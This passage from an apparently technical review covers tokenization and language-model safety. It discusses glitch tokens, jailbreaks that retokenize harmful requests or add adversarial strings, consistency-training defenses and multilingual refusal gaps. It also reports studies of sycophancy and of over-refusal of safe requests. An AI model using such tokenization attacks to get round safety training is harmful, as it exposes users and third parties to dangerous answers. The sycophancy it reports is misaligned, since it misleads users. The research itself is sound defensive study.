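- the score of t rises by η(1 − pₜ)‖h‖²,
- the score of every other token v falls by η pᵥ‖h‖².

A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its score down. The push is proportional to the token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. The model therefore learns not to write the token, but it learns nothing about reading it, because the gradient reaches an input embedding only when its token is in the text. The embedding keeps its random starting values, apart from weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero.

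This applies to models with separate input and output vectors for each token. Some models, especially small ones, use one vector for both. In those models, the updates that lower an absent token's probability also change its input embedding, but they carry no information about what the token means. All the absent tokens get nearly the same updates, so their vectors drift in the same direction.

Alignment losses can behave differently on the output side. When DPO or reinforcement learning makes a bad answer's tokens less probable, it slightly raises the scores of all other tokens, including those that never occur. On the input side, a token that isn't in the text gets no gradient under any loss.

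### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found tokens like this by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

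They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that failed. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". For the other 133 or so, the GPT-3 model dodged the request, spelled out unrelated words or produced insults, including "You're a jerk" in reply to "StreamerBot".

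Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer's corpus contained web text that the developers later left out of the model's training data. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, supports this by tracing some of the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user, and a group of tokens including "quickShip" and "wcsstore" came from online shop software. These strings were common enough in the tokenizer's corpus to become tokens, but were rare or absent in the training data.

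Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search into a procedure based on the model's own vectors:

1. Take entries that almost certainly never occur in training, such as reserved ones, and average their output vectors.
2. Rank the other entries by how close their vectors are to that average.
3. Ask the model to repeat the closest ones, and keep those it can't repeat.

They found that under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, or 100 to 1,000 entries in a vocabulary of 100,000.

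Under-trained tokens have causes besides a mismatch between corpora. Byte-pair encoding leaves behind tokens that served as steps towards longer ones. For example, Qwen3.8's vocabulary includes "rastructure" because the merges that build "Infrastructure" pass through it, but the encoder rarely outputs it. The last merges also tend to produce rare strings. Rana and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with ordinary merges and the other with common multi-word phrases. The tokenizer with the phrases had far fewer under-trained tokens.

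Recent models still have glitch tokens, but the number found depends heavily on the test. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Fails any test | Fails to repeat the token |
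|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |

The two studies counted different things, so their figures don't mean that the problem has grown tenfold since 2024. Land and Bartolo tested only tokens whose vectors already looked unused, while Tang and colleagues count any failure, which would include harmless ones like "ignty". The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one fails on 39% more tokens. Many of these failures therefore reflect the model's ability rather than whether the token was in its training data.

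Other evidence about current models also needs careful reading. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as a sign that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but that post is about the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Those words are ordinary, and the model seems to fill in what the prompt left out. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) concluded from the model's weights that OpenAI had trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter replied that many things affect the length of an embedding, and that the argument from weight decay fails if the model uses one vector for input and output. Alarming tokens can also be well trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B that left a strong trace in the output vectors, which suggests that they appeared often in the training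 data.

Glitch tokens can also affect safety. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4%. They then replaced each glitch token, where they could, with other tokens that spell the same string and that the model had been able to repeat, spell and count in earlier tests. Unsafe answers fell to 6.1%. The text and the models' weights were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the tokens.

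### How much of the vocabulary does alignment training reach?

Alignment data is much smaller than pretraining data, so it should cover much less of the vocabulary. None of these studies measures the gap, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose pretraining uses 15 trillion tokens and alignment training uses 100 million, and one in every 100 million tokens in both is a particular rare token. That token would appear about 150,000 times in pretraining and once, on average, in alignment training. If tokens this rare occur at random, about 37% of them won't appear in the alignment data at all.

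Alignment training leaves the input embeddings of tokens it barely covers as they were after pretraining, but it can still change how the model responds to those tokens. For example, pretraining gives a rare word for a poison an embedding close to those of better-known poisons. When safety training teaches the rest of the network to refuse requests about the better-known poisons, much of that behavior should carry over to requests that use the rare word.

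Glitch tokens are a poor guide to what happens with rare words in general, because a glitch token has no useful embedding for safety training to build on. They also cause strange behaviour in GPT-2, which had no safety training. They show that safety training can't make up for an embedding that pretraining left untrained, but they are not evidence that a model will answer a harmful request just because a word in it is missing from the alignment data.

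### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Models are surprisingly good at reading text that isn't split into its usual tokens. Wolf and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which found that models can understand text even when they receive it one character at a time. They also cite Kaplan and colleagues (2025), who found that the first few layers gather the pieces of a word at the position of its last piece, and later layers turn them into something close to the embedding the word would have had as a single token. Models presumably learn this from ordinary text, because the usual tokenization also splits many rare words.

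This ability has limits. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, the encoder also had to split many normal tokens. "Infrastructure", for example, became three tokens, and Qwen3.8 then failed at least one of the three tests on it. Qwen3.8 failed in this way on 6.5% of its normal tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.7%.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of the smallest possible change, splitting one token in two. They took 20 sentences and a fixed continuation for each, and tried every allowed split, 526 in all, on the base version of OLMo-2-7B, a model that has had no alignment training. For each split they computed

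Δ = −log P(continuation | split prompt) + log P(continuation | canonical prompt).

The median Δ was +0.11 nats (units of the natural logarithm), meaning the split made the continuation about 10% less probable. In 39% of cases, the split made the continuation more probable. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" gave a Δ of 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that made the continuation less probable, the worst tenth accounted for a third of their total Δ.

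Which splits will matter is hard to predict. The sentence a split is in explains 18% of the variance in Δ, and adding seven features of the split, such as how rare the token is and where the cut falls, raises this only to 21%. Wolf and colleagues also made up to 20 splits in a row, in random order, in 16 of the sentences. The continuation became less probable on average in every sentence, but in nine of them each new split had a larger effect than the last, and in four it had a smaller effect.

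They repeated the single splits on aligned versions of OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Supervised fine-tuning changed which splits matter, and later training stages mostly kept the new pattern. About 10% of the base model's pattern remained in Olmo 3, and 30% to 44% in the other two. Alignment training can therefore change how a model handles unusual tokens even though the training data normally contains none.

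Retokenizing a harmful request can make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse it, even though the text is unchanged. This is a risk for models with public weights and for services that accept token IDs directly. People typing into a chat window can't retokenize a request, because the encoder chooses the tokens.

### Why retokenize the prompt and not the answer?

An obvious remedy is to include non-canonical tokens in the training data. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about where to put them.

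Randomly retokenizing the answers that the model learns to predict adds the tokenizer's entropy to the lowest loss any model can reach, as the earlier decomposition of the token-level cross-entropy loss shows. If all 4,096 ways of splitting "Hotwire a car" were allowed and equally likely, the increase for that string would be log 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. The decomposition's KL term also trains the model to reproduce the random splits, so it learns to produce non-canonical tokenizations itself.

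The second proposition is about retokenizing only the prompt. Let z be the prompt and y the answer, and suppose that the training program cuts z at random without looking at y. Then

average loss = H(y | z) + average KL(true answers ‖ model's answers given the retokenized prompt) + cost of non-canonical answers.

H(y | z) is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the prompt is known. The last term is the extra loss from putting probability on non-canonical versions of the answer. A perfect model can bring both terms other than H(y | z) to zero, so the minimum loss is H(y | z), the same as in canonical training. The proof works because the way a prompt is split into tokens adds no information about the right answer beyond what is in the text.

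Canonical training specifies what the model should do with only one tokenization of each prompt. By the second proposition, a developer can specify the behavior for the others too without giving up any performance at the optimum. This result assumes an ideal model with unlimited data. A real network has to fit the new inputs with the same parameters it uses for everything else, so it may lose some performance.

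An experiment by Wolf and colleagues is consistent with the first proposition. They trained models on prompts and answers that were both retokenized with a method called StochasTok. At the three highest settings, 42% to 92% of the tokens the models wrote were non-canonical. When they retokenized only the prompts, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues build on the second proposition with a method called consistency training. It teaches a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as it already responds to the canonical one. They start with two copies of a safety-trained model and freeze one of them as a reference. Each training example then goes as follows:

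1. The reference reads a prompt in canonical tokens and writes an answer of up to 128 tokens.
2. The program draws eight random tokenizations of the prompt, which have 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical one on average. The markers of the chat format stay canonical.
3. The model in training reads each tokenization followed by the reference's answer. At every token of the answer, the program computes the KL divergence between the reference's prediction, given the canonical prompt, and the model's own. It adds these up to get one number dᵢ for each tokenization.
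4. The program computes d₀ in the same way for the canonical prompt, so that the model's normal behaviour stays in place.
5. It keeps the two largest of the eight numbers, and the loss is (d₀ + the two largest) ÷ 3.

The method needs no refusal labels or human answers. The reference model generates the answers, so on average the sum in step 3 equals the total KL between the two models' answers, up to the 128-token cap. As with the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, this total hardly depends on how the answers are split into tokens.

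In one variant, step 3 instead compares the two models' internal vectors at the end of the prompt. Training covered 5,600 prompts, counting repeats, and 28% of them were harmful requests. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. The second column is the share of 200 new harmful requests that the model answered unsafely when an attacker chose the tokenization. The third is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding test questions that the model refused.

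| Training | Unsafe answers under attack | Safe requests refused | Change on GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | |
| Imitating the reference, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −4.2 |
| StochasTok, low setting | 20.5% | 10.8% | −17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −12.8 |
| Consistency, KL | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.3 |
| Consistency, internal vectors | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.7 |
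| Consistency, KL, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% | |

Consistency training with the KL objective cut unsafe answers from 40% to 2% and barely changed how often the model refused safe requests. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of prompts reduced unsafe answers as much but lowered accuracy more. Its refusal rate of 23.5% comes from a single run, and two other runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%, so the difference in refusal rates between the two methods is less certain.

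The protection depends on deep retokenization, which splits the prompts into many more tokens, and on including harmful prompts in the training data. When the sampler added only 28% more tokens to the prompts, unsafe answers fell to 16.5% instead of 2%. With harmless prompts alone, 31.5% of answers were still unsafe. The data also needs harmless prompts, because a model trained only on harmful ones refused 61% of the safe requests in the test set and 47% of ordinary instructions.

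Extra tokenizations don't make up for a lack of prompts. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, Wolf and colleagues kept an eighth of the harmful prompts and cut the harmless ones in proportion. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.2% to 6.0%. When they also drew eight times as many tokenizations of each remaining prompt, it rose to 20.6%. However, drawing more tokenizations also cut the canonical prompt's share of the loss from a third to a seventeenth, which could have hurt the model by itself. The number of prompts made little difference when the team matched internal vectors at the end of the prompt and along the answer.

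Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers for all these rates, and it is too strict. A person checked 56 answers it had marked unsafe in an earlier round of the experiment and found only 39 of them harmful. A second automatic judge gave lower rates throughout but still found much less harm after consistency training than before.

### Costs on smaller models and other attacks

The method did more damage to two smaller models. With the KL objective, Llama-3.2-3B went from 32% unsafe answers to 0.5%, but lost 7.5 points on GSM8K and 22 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It also refused 19% of safe requests, up from 6%. Gemma-3-4B went from 38.5% unsafe answers to 9.5% and lost 9 points on GSM8K and 23 on IFEval, but it didn't refuse safe requests more often.

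A model that resists unusual tokens isn't necessarily safer against attacks that change the text. Wolf and colleagues tried one such attack, which adds a string to the end of the request.

| Unsafe answers with an added string | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.5% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| Consistency, KL | 81.6% | 22.5% | 73.5% |
| Consistency, internal vectors at the end of the prompt | 45.5% | 17.0% | 24.5% |

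The KL objective made two of the three models more vulnerable to this attack. Matching internal vectors at the end of the prompt made all three less vulnerable, but it did the most harm to their other abilities. Gemma's score on GSM8K fell by 54 points, and Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 29. Gemma also gave degenerate answers, such as one repeated token, to 29% of safe requests, so part of its apparent safety may come from being less able to answer anything.

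Protection did carry over to spelling mistakes. Randomly changing eight characters of a harmful request raised OLMo's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After either kind of consistency training, the rate with the same number of changes was at most 1%. Misspelled words also break into unusual tokens, so this result fits the conjecture in *Broken Tokens?* that models treat retokenized text as if it were misspelled. The result also matters more in practice, since anyone can make a typing mistake.

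### Does the model fail to understand the request, or fail to refuse it?

A model might answer a retokenized harmful request because its safety training was too narrow. In that case, it understands the request but learned to refuse such requests only in their canonical tokens. Or it might understand less as the text breaks into smaller pieces, and miss that the request is harmful.

Wolf and colleagues looked for evidence inside OLMo-2-7B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from the model's internal vector at one position, here the end of the prompt. Using only canonical prompts, they trained one probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to sort harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or weapons. The table shows the probes' accuracy on 63 new harmful requests.

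| Tokenization | Recognized as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random, as many tokens as in the attack | 60% | 57% |
| Chosen by the attack | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would give 35% accuracy. Random retokenization lowers the accuracy of both probes, as expected if the model understands less. The attack lowers the harmfulness probe's accuracy by another 29 points but doesn't lower the topic probe's any further. Unsafe answers follow a similar pattern, at 23% for random tokenizations and 40% for the attack, so random tokenization alone produces more than half of the total effect.

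The attack's extra effect looks like evidence that safety training is narrow, though selection could produce some of it. An attack counts as successful only if the model gives a harmful and relevant answer, which requires understanding the request. The successful cases will therefore tend to be those where the model still understood the topic but didn't refuse.

The rest of the model's refusal mechanism seems to be intact. Wolf and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, then added it to the model's vectors while it answered 80 requests on which the attack had worked. The model refused 79% of them, and 5% of its answers were unsafe. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, 92.5% of the answers were still unsafe. However, in an earlier round of the experiment, the same kind of difference vector also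 made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests, which weakens this evidence.

Training on retokenized harmless prompts alone is a better test of the two explanations. If the model's only problem were reading, training on any retokenized text should restore refusal. The training did improve reading, removing about three quarters of the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for retokenized and canonical harmful requests. But the harmfulness probe still detected only 33% of attacked requests, up from 32%, and unsafe answers fell only from 40% to 31.5%. When the training included harmful prompts, the probe detected 92%.

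This favours the view that safety training is too narrow, but it doesn't rule out that models misread the prompts. The quarter of the distance that remained may be the part that matters for recognizing harm. Recognizing that a request is harmful is also part of understanding it, so the two explanations overlap. Refusal may be easier to disrupt than topic, because it depends largely on the first few tokens of the answer, where a small shift in probability can turn a refusal into compliance.

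Canonical tokens aren't inherently safer, either. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the glitch tokens were the canonical encoding, and replacing them with non-canonical tokens made the models safer. Both results make sense if a model behaves most safely on tokens that it learned in pretraining and that its safety training covered, directly or through similar text.

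## Does tokenization explain why safety training is weaker in some languages?

Language models refuse harmful requests less often in languages that are rare on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used machine translation to give three open models the same 572 harmful requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, such as English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

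| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from about 1% in high-resource languages to 10% in low-resource ones. So the models became worse at treating harmful and harmless requests differently, rather than simply more permissive.

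Tokenizers also tend to split text in these languages into more tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites Petrov and colleagues' finding that the number of tokens needed for the same text varies 2- to 15-fold across languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a tokenizer's fertility (the average number of tokens per word) on eight Indian languages before and after its developers extended the vocabulary.

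| Tokens per word | Original tokenizer | Extended tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 |
| Bengali | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Marathi | 3.10 | 1.94 |
| Gujarati | 3.61 | 1.91 |
| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 |
| Kannada | 3.86 | 2.34 |
| Telugu | 3.96 | 2.37 |
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 |

A better tokenizer vocabulary would help close the refusal gap between languages if splitting words into many small tokens weakens safety training. But the splitting and the weak refusals may both come from a shortage of training text, in which case a better vocabulary would reduce the number of tokens but might do little for safety.

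### How finer cutting could weaken refusals

Losses that average over tokens give languages unequal weight in training, but only if the alignment data includes those languages, and it probably includes very little Somali or Khmer. Rules that protect the first few tokens of a refusal also cover fewer words in languages where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces.

A third possibility is that the model misinterprets the request. A harmful word that is one token in English may be split into four in another language, and the model has to infer its meaning from the pieces. If it does this badly, the request may not seem harmful enough to trigger a refusal. This is the most plausible of the three explanations for a language with almost no alignment data, because it applies even if the model learned to refuse entirely from English data.

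### Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations and measured each tokenizer's fertility on the same prompts. The study counted refusals, harmful answers and unclear answers separately.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Tokens per Somali word |
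|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.20 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 2.51 |

The gap between English and Somali refusal rates ranges from 40 to 93 percentage points. All four tokenizers use about 1.09 tokens per English word and at least twice as many per Somali word.

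Gemma has the lowest Somali fertility and the highest Somali refusal rate, which Dahir takes as partial support for the tokenization hypothesis. Aya has the second-lowest fertility but refuses least, which doesn't fit. Among the models other than Gemma, refusal rises with fertility, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The fertilities also differ by only 14% between the lowest and the highest, which is too little to explain much of the twelvefold difference in refusal rates by itself. Training data is a better explanation for Aya, whose developers don't list Somali among its 23 supported languages.

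Of the 303 Somali responses that weren't refusals, 273 were unclear, meaning incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. The other 30 complied with the harmful requests, but only nine of them were in coherent Somali, all from Gemma. Dahir also asked the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Aya and Llama each to 2%, and Qwen to none.

A model that can't answer a harmless question in Somali is unlikely to write a clear refusal in it. When its responses were clear enough to classify, Qwen refused 86% of the time, the same rate as Gemma. Splitting Somali words into many small tokens may be one reason these models write the language so badly, but that would be a weakness in their general Somali ability rather than in what safety training taught them.

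### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They avoided the problem of incoherent answers by having models score fixed answers instead of writing their own. Each prompt states an opinion or a plan, such as evading taxes through an offshore company, and comes with two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that declines or disagrees. The model counts as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing answer has the higher mean log-probability per token. The study made 1.1 million comparisons across 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic, in 38 languages and with six models.

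| Sycophancy rate | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The zero-shot languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which barely appear in instruction-tuning data. Every model was 11 to 36 points more sycophantic in these languages than in high-resource ones.

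A model that couldn't read the language at all would choose between the two answers more or less at random and score about 50%. Most of the increases in the table are towards 50%, so much of the apparent rise in sycophancy could be due to poorer comprehension. The gap was also about the same size for every kind of topic. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, and 18.2 on neutral ones, such as diet. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most, but a general loss of comprehension would produce the same pattern. It wouldn't explain all of the results, though, since several models agreed with more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages like Khmer and Lao.

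Shah and colleagues attribute part of the increase to tokenization. They report that fertility correlates strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, are exceptions. Shah and colleagues say both have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently, and that neither is noticeably more sycophantic in the low-resource languages, most of which are Indian. Both do get worse in the zero-shot languages. They call these results "causal evidence" that safety depends on vocabulary coverage.

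Shah and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that tokenization explains why safety training is weaker in some languages, because the tokenizers weren't the only difference. They say that both models had specialized alignment for those languages, and elsewhere they name training data coverage as the deciding factor.

### A score that depends on the tokenizer

The sycophancy score also divides by the number of tokens, so, as with SimPO, splitting the text differently can change which answer scores higher. There is reason to expect such errors to favour agreement, because agreeing answers tend to repeat the user's words. When an answer repeats a word from the prompt, the model can copy it, so every token after the word's first is nearly certain. Splitting the word into more tokens therefore adds easily predicted tokens and raises the answer's average. In all three examples that Shah and colleagues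 print, the agreeing answer repeats more of the prompt's words than the other answer. In the example about government, it repeats "strict authoritarian governments" and "messy democracies", while the other answer repeats little more than "centralized control".

Higher fertility could therefore raise the measured sycophancy rate even if the model's preferences between the two texts stayed the same. The same effect could make models with efficient tokenizers look better. Its size is unknown, but scoring the same answers per character would give a rough estimate.

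Shah and colleagues measure fertility as tokens per word and use spaces to find the words, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words. A whole phrase may be counted as one word, which inflates fertility in three of the five zero-shot languages. The same error affects Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are in the high-resource group, so it could strengthen or weaken the overall correlation.

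Shah and colleagues also found that a language's family and script predict sycophancy much better than its resource group alone. For Mistral, adding them to the regression raised the share of variance explained from 67% to 88%. But 13 of the 38 languages are each the only one in the sample with its script, so the regression can fit their sycophancy rates perfectly, whatever causes them.

### Can statistics separate fertility from data?

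Even with a perfect measure of sycophancy, a correlation between fertility and sycophancy wouldn't show that one causes the other. Suppose the amount of training text has a correlation of −0.8 with both fertility and sycophancy, and fertility itself has no effect on sycophancy. Fertility and sycophancy would still have a correlation of (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64.

A common remedy is to include the amount of text in the regression and see whether fertility still predicts anything. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) did this for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. In each language, they computed the difference between the model's average internal vector when it answers normally and its average when it plays a role, such as a character in a story. They call this difference the assistant axis. They didn't study refusals directly, but the axis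 has some bearing on safety, because moving the model along it towards the assistant cut harmful answers to a role-play attack from 51% to 23%.

The axis was most similar to the English one in Spanish (cosine similarity 0.91) and least similar in Swahili (0.38). Both this similarity and the axis's length increased with a language's share of Common Crawl. When the regression included both share and fertility, share still predicted both measures, while fertility still predicted similarity to English (p = 0.005) but no longer predicted length (p = 0.544).

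The second result could mean that tokenization has an effect of its own, but it could also come from measuring the amount of training data badly. Nobody outside the company knows how much text in each language Qwen3 was trained on, so Common Crawl share is only a stand-in. In the example above, where fertility has no effect, suppose Common Crawl share has a correlation of 0.8 with the true amount of text. Fertility and sycophancy would still have a partial correlation of 0.39 after controlling for Common Crawl share. Fertility may even be a better guide to Qwen's training data than Common Crawl share is, if the company trained the tokenizer on a similar mixture of text.

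A language's share of Common Crawl can be a poor estimate of how much of it a model was trained on. Yoo and colleagues think that Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese company, was probably trained on more Chinese than Common Crawl would suggest. Refusal rates also don't always rise with the amount of data in a language. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 75% in Greek and 77% in Hebrew, both of which are rarer on the web.

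Cases where fertility is high for reasons other than scarce data are more informative. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* describes such a case in abugidas, scripts that write most vowels as marks attached to consonants. A common rule for splitting text before the merges treats these marks as breaks, which raises fertility however much text the tokenizer learns from. Developers can mistake the result for a data shortage and collect more text, which doesn't help. Most Indian languages use abugidas, as do Burmese and Khmer. Fertility is therefore more than a proxy for data in these languages, which are the ones where the sycophancy study found large gaps.

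*LAMB* (2026) compared 12 tokenizers on Latin and found that lower fertility went with higher scores. The correlation was −0.94 for identifying parts of speech and −0.80 for recognizing names. But the LAMB model, which was pretrained on a different corpus from the one used to train its tokenizer, has the highest fertility of any Latin-specific model and some of the highest scores. The paper suggests that low fertility is partly a sign that a model's training corpus resembles its tokenizer's. These tests measure language ability, so they aren't direct evidence about refusals.

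### Recognizing harm and acting on it

To find out where refusal fails inside the models, Aziz and colleagues averaged each model's internal vectors at the end of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless requests. Removing the resulting direction from the vectors almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut them to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the models depend on it to refuse.

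They then measured how far each low-resource request points in this direction, which they called its harmfulness score. In most languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. This held even in many cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range where the model normally refuses.

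Adding more of the direction during generation restored many of the refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. To keep the model from refusing everything, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to determine when to add the direction and when to remove it. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%.

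This is strong evidence against the idea that fine cutting leaves the model with no sense of what the request means. Tokenization could still play a smaller role, because something has to lower the harmfulness scores, and fine cutting could be part of it. Wolf and colleagues showed that this can happen in English, where their probes missed many harmful requests once the words were cut into random pieces. But those cuts were unusual, whereas a Somali word in its canonical pieces is split the same way as in training, so the model has had at least some training on it.

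Adding the direction can also work whatever lowered the score, so its success doesn't reveal the cause. It doesn't always work, though. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier labelled 84% of harmful requests as harmful, but the model still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests after the direction was added.

The claim that models recognize harm in these languages is uncertain because the harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions. The direction may therefore partly reflect differences in topic or style. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless versions in nearly the same wording, and found that harmfulness became hard to detect in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

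Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also found a weaker signal. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests separately in English and in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English difference was present in each of the others:

retained share = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference).

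The share was below 10% in almost every case. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Even when the share is small, the scores can still separate harmful from harmless requests if they don't vary much, so most of these results are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues. Swahili in Qwen2.5 is harder to reconcile, because the share was slightly negative, meaning that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone, which may account for some of the difference.

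### Fragmentation as a confounder

Oppong and colleagues name tokenization as a possible confounder, especially in Amharic, which has its own script. They think splitting words into many tokens probably distorts the model's internal vectors before the stage that determines whether it refuses. Native speakers who read the models' Amharic answers found broken script and repeated prompts.

Oppong and colleagues compared refusals across languages using the average log-probability per token of standard refusal phrases. Their own results suggest that this measure does not correct for differences in tokenization, although the researchers say it does.

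| Language | Mean log-probability per token, best refusal phrase | Probability of any standard refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.28 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.56 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.74 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.51 | 0.23% |

The models are most likely to refuse in Amharic when measured by the average per token, but least likely when measured by total probability. The two columns don't cover exactly the same phrases, but one would expect this reversal if Amharic words break into many tokens and most of the later ones are easy to predict.

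In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tried to rule out one tokenization problem. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label every response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict standard, because even if each version had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

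Pattnayak and Chowdhuri then ran 5,000 of the prompts through the tokenizers of two older models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. Neither produced any unknown tokens, the placeholders that some tokenizers use for text they can't represent. Their average fertilities were 1.33 and 1.47. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that gaps in script coverage are unlikely to explain the inconsistent labels.

That conclusion is reasonable but limited. None of the ten tested models uses either tokenizer, and tokenizers that start from bytes never need unknown tokens, so a count of zero doesn't show how finely they split text. The original tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* averaged 3.55 tokens per word across its eight Indian languages, more than twice as many as either tokenizer in the check.

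### Changing only the tokenizer

The best way to separate the effect of fertility from the effect of data is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models, each with about 1 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a training data mixture of 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies start with the same embeddings.

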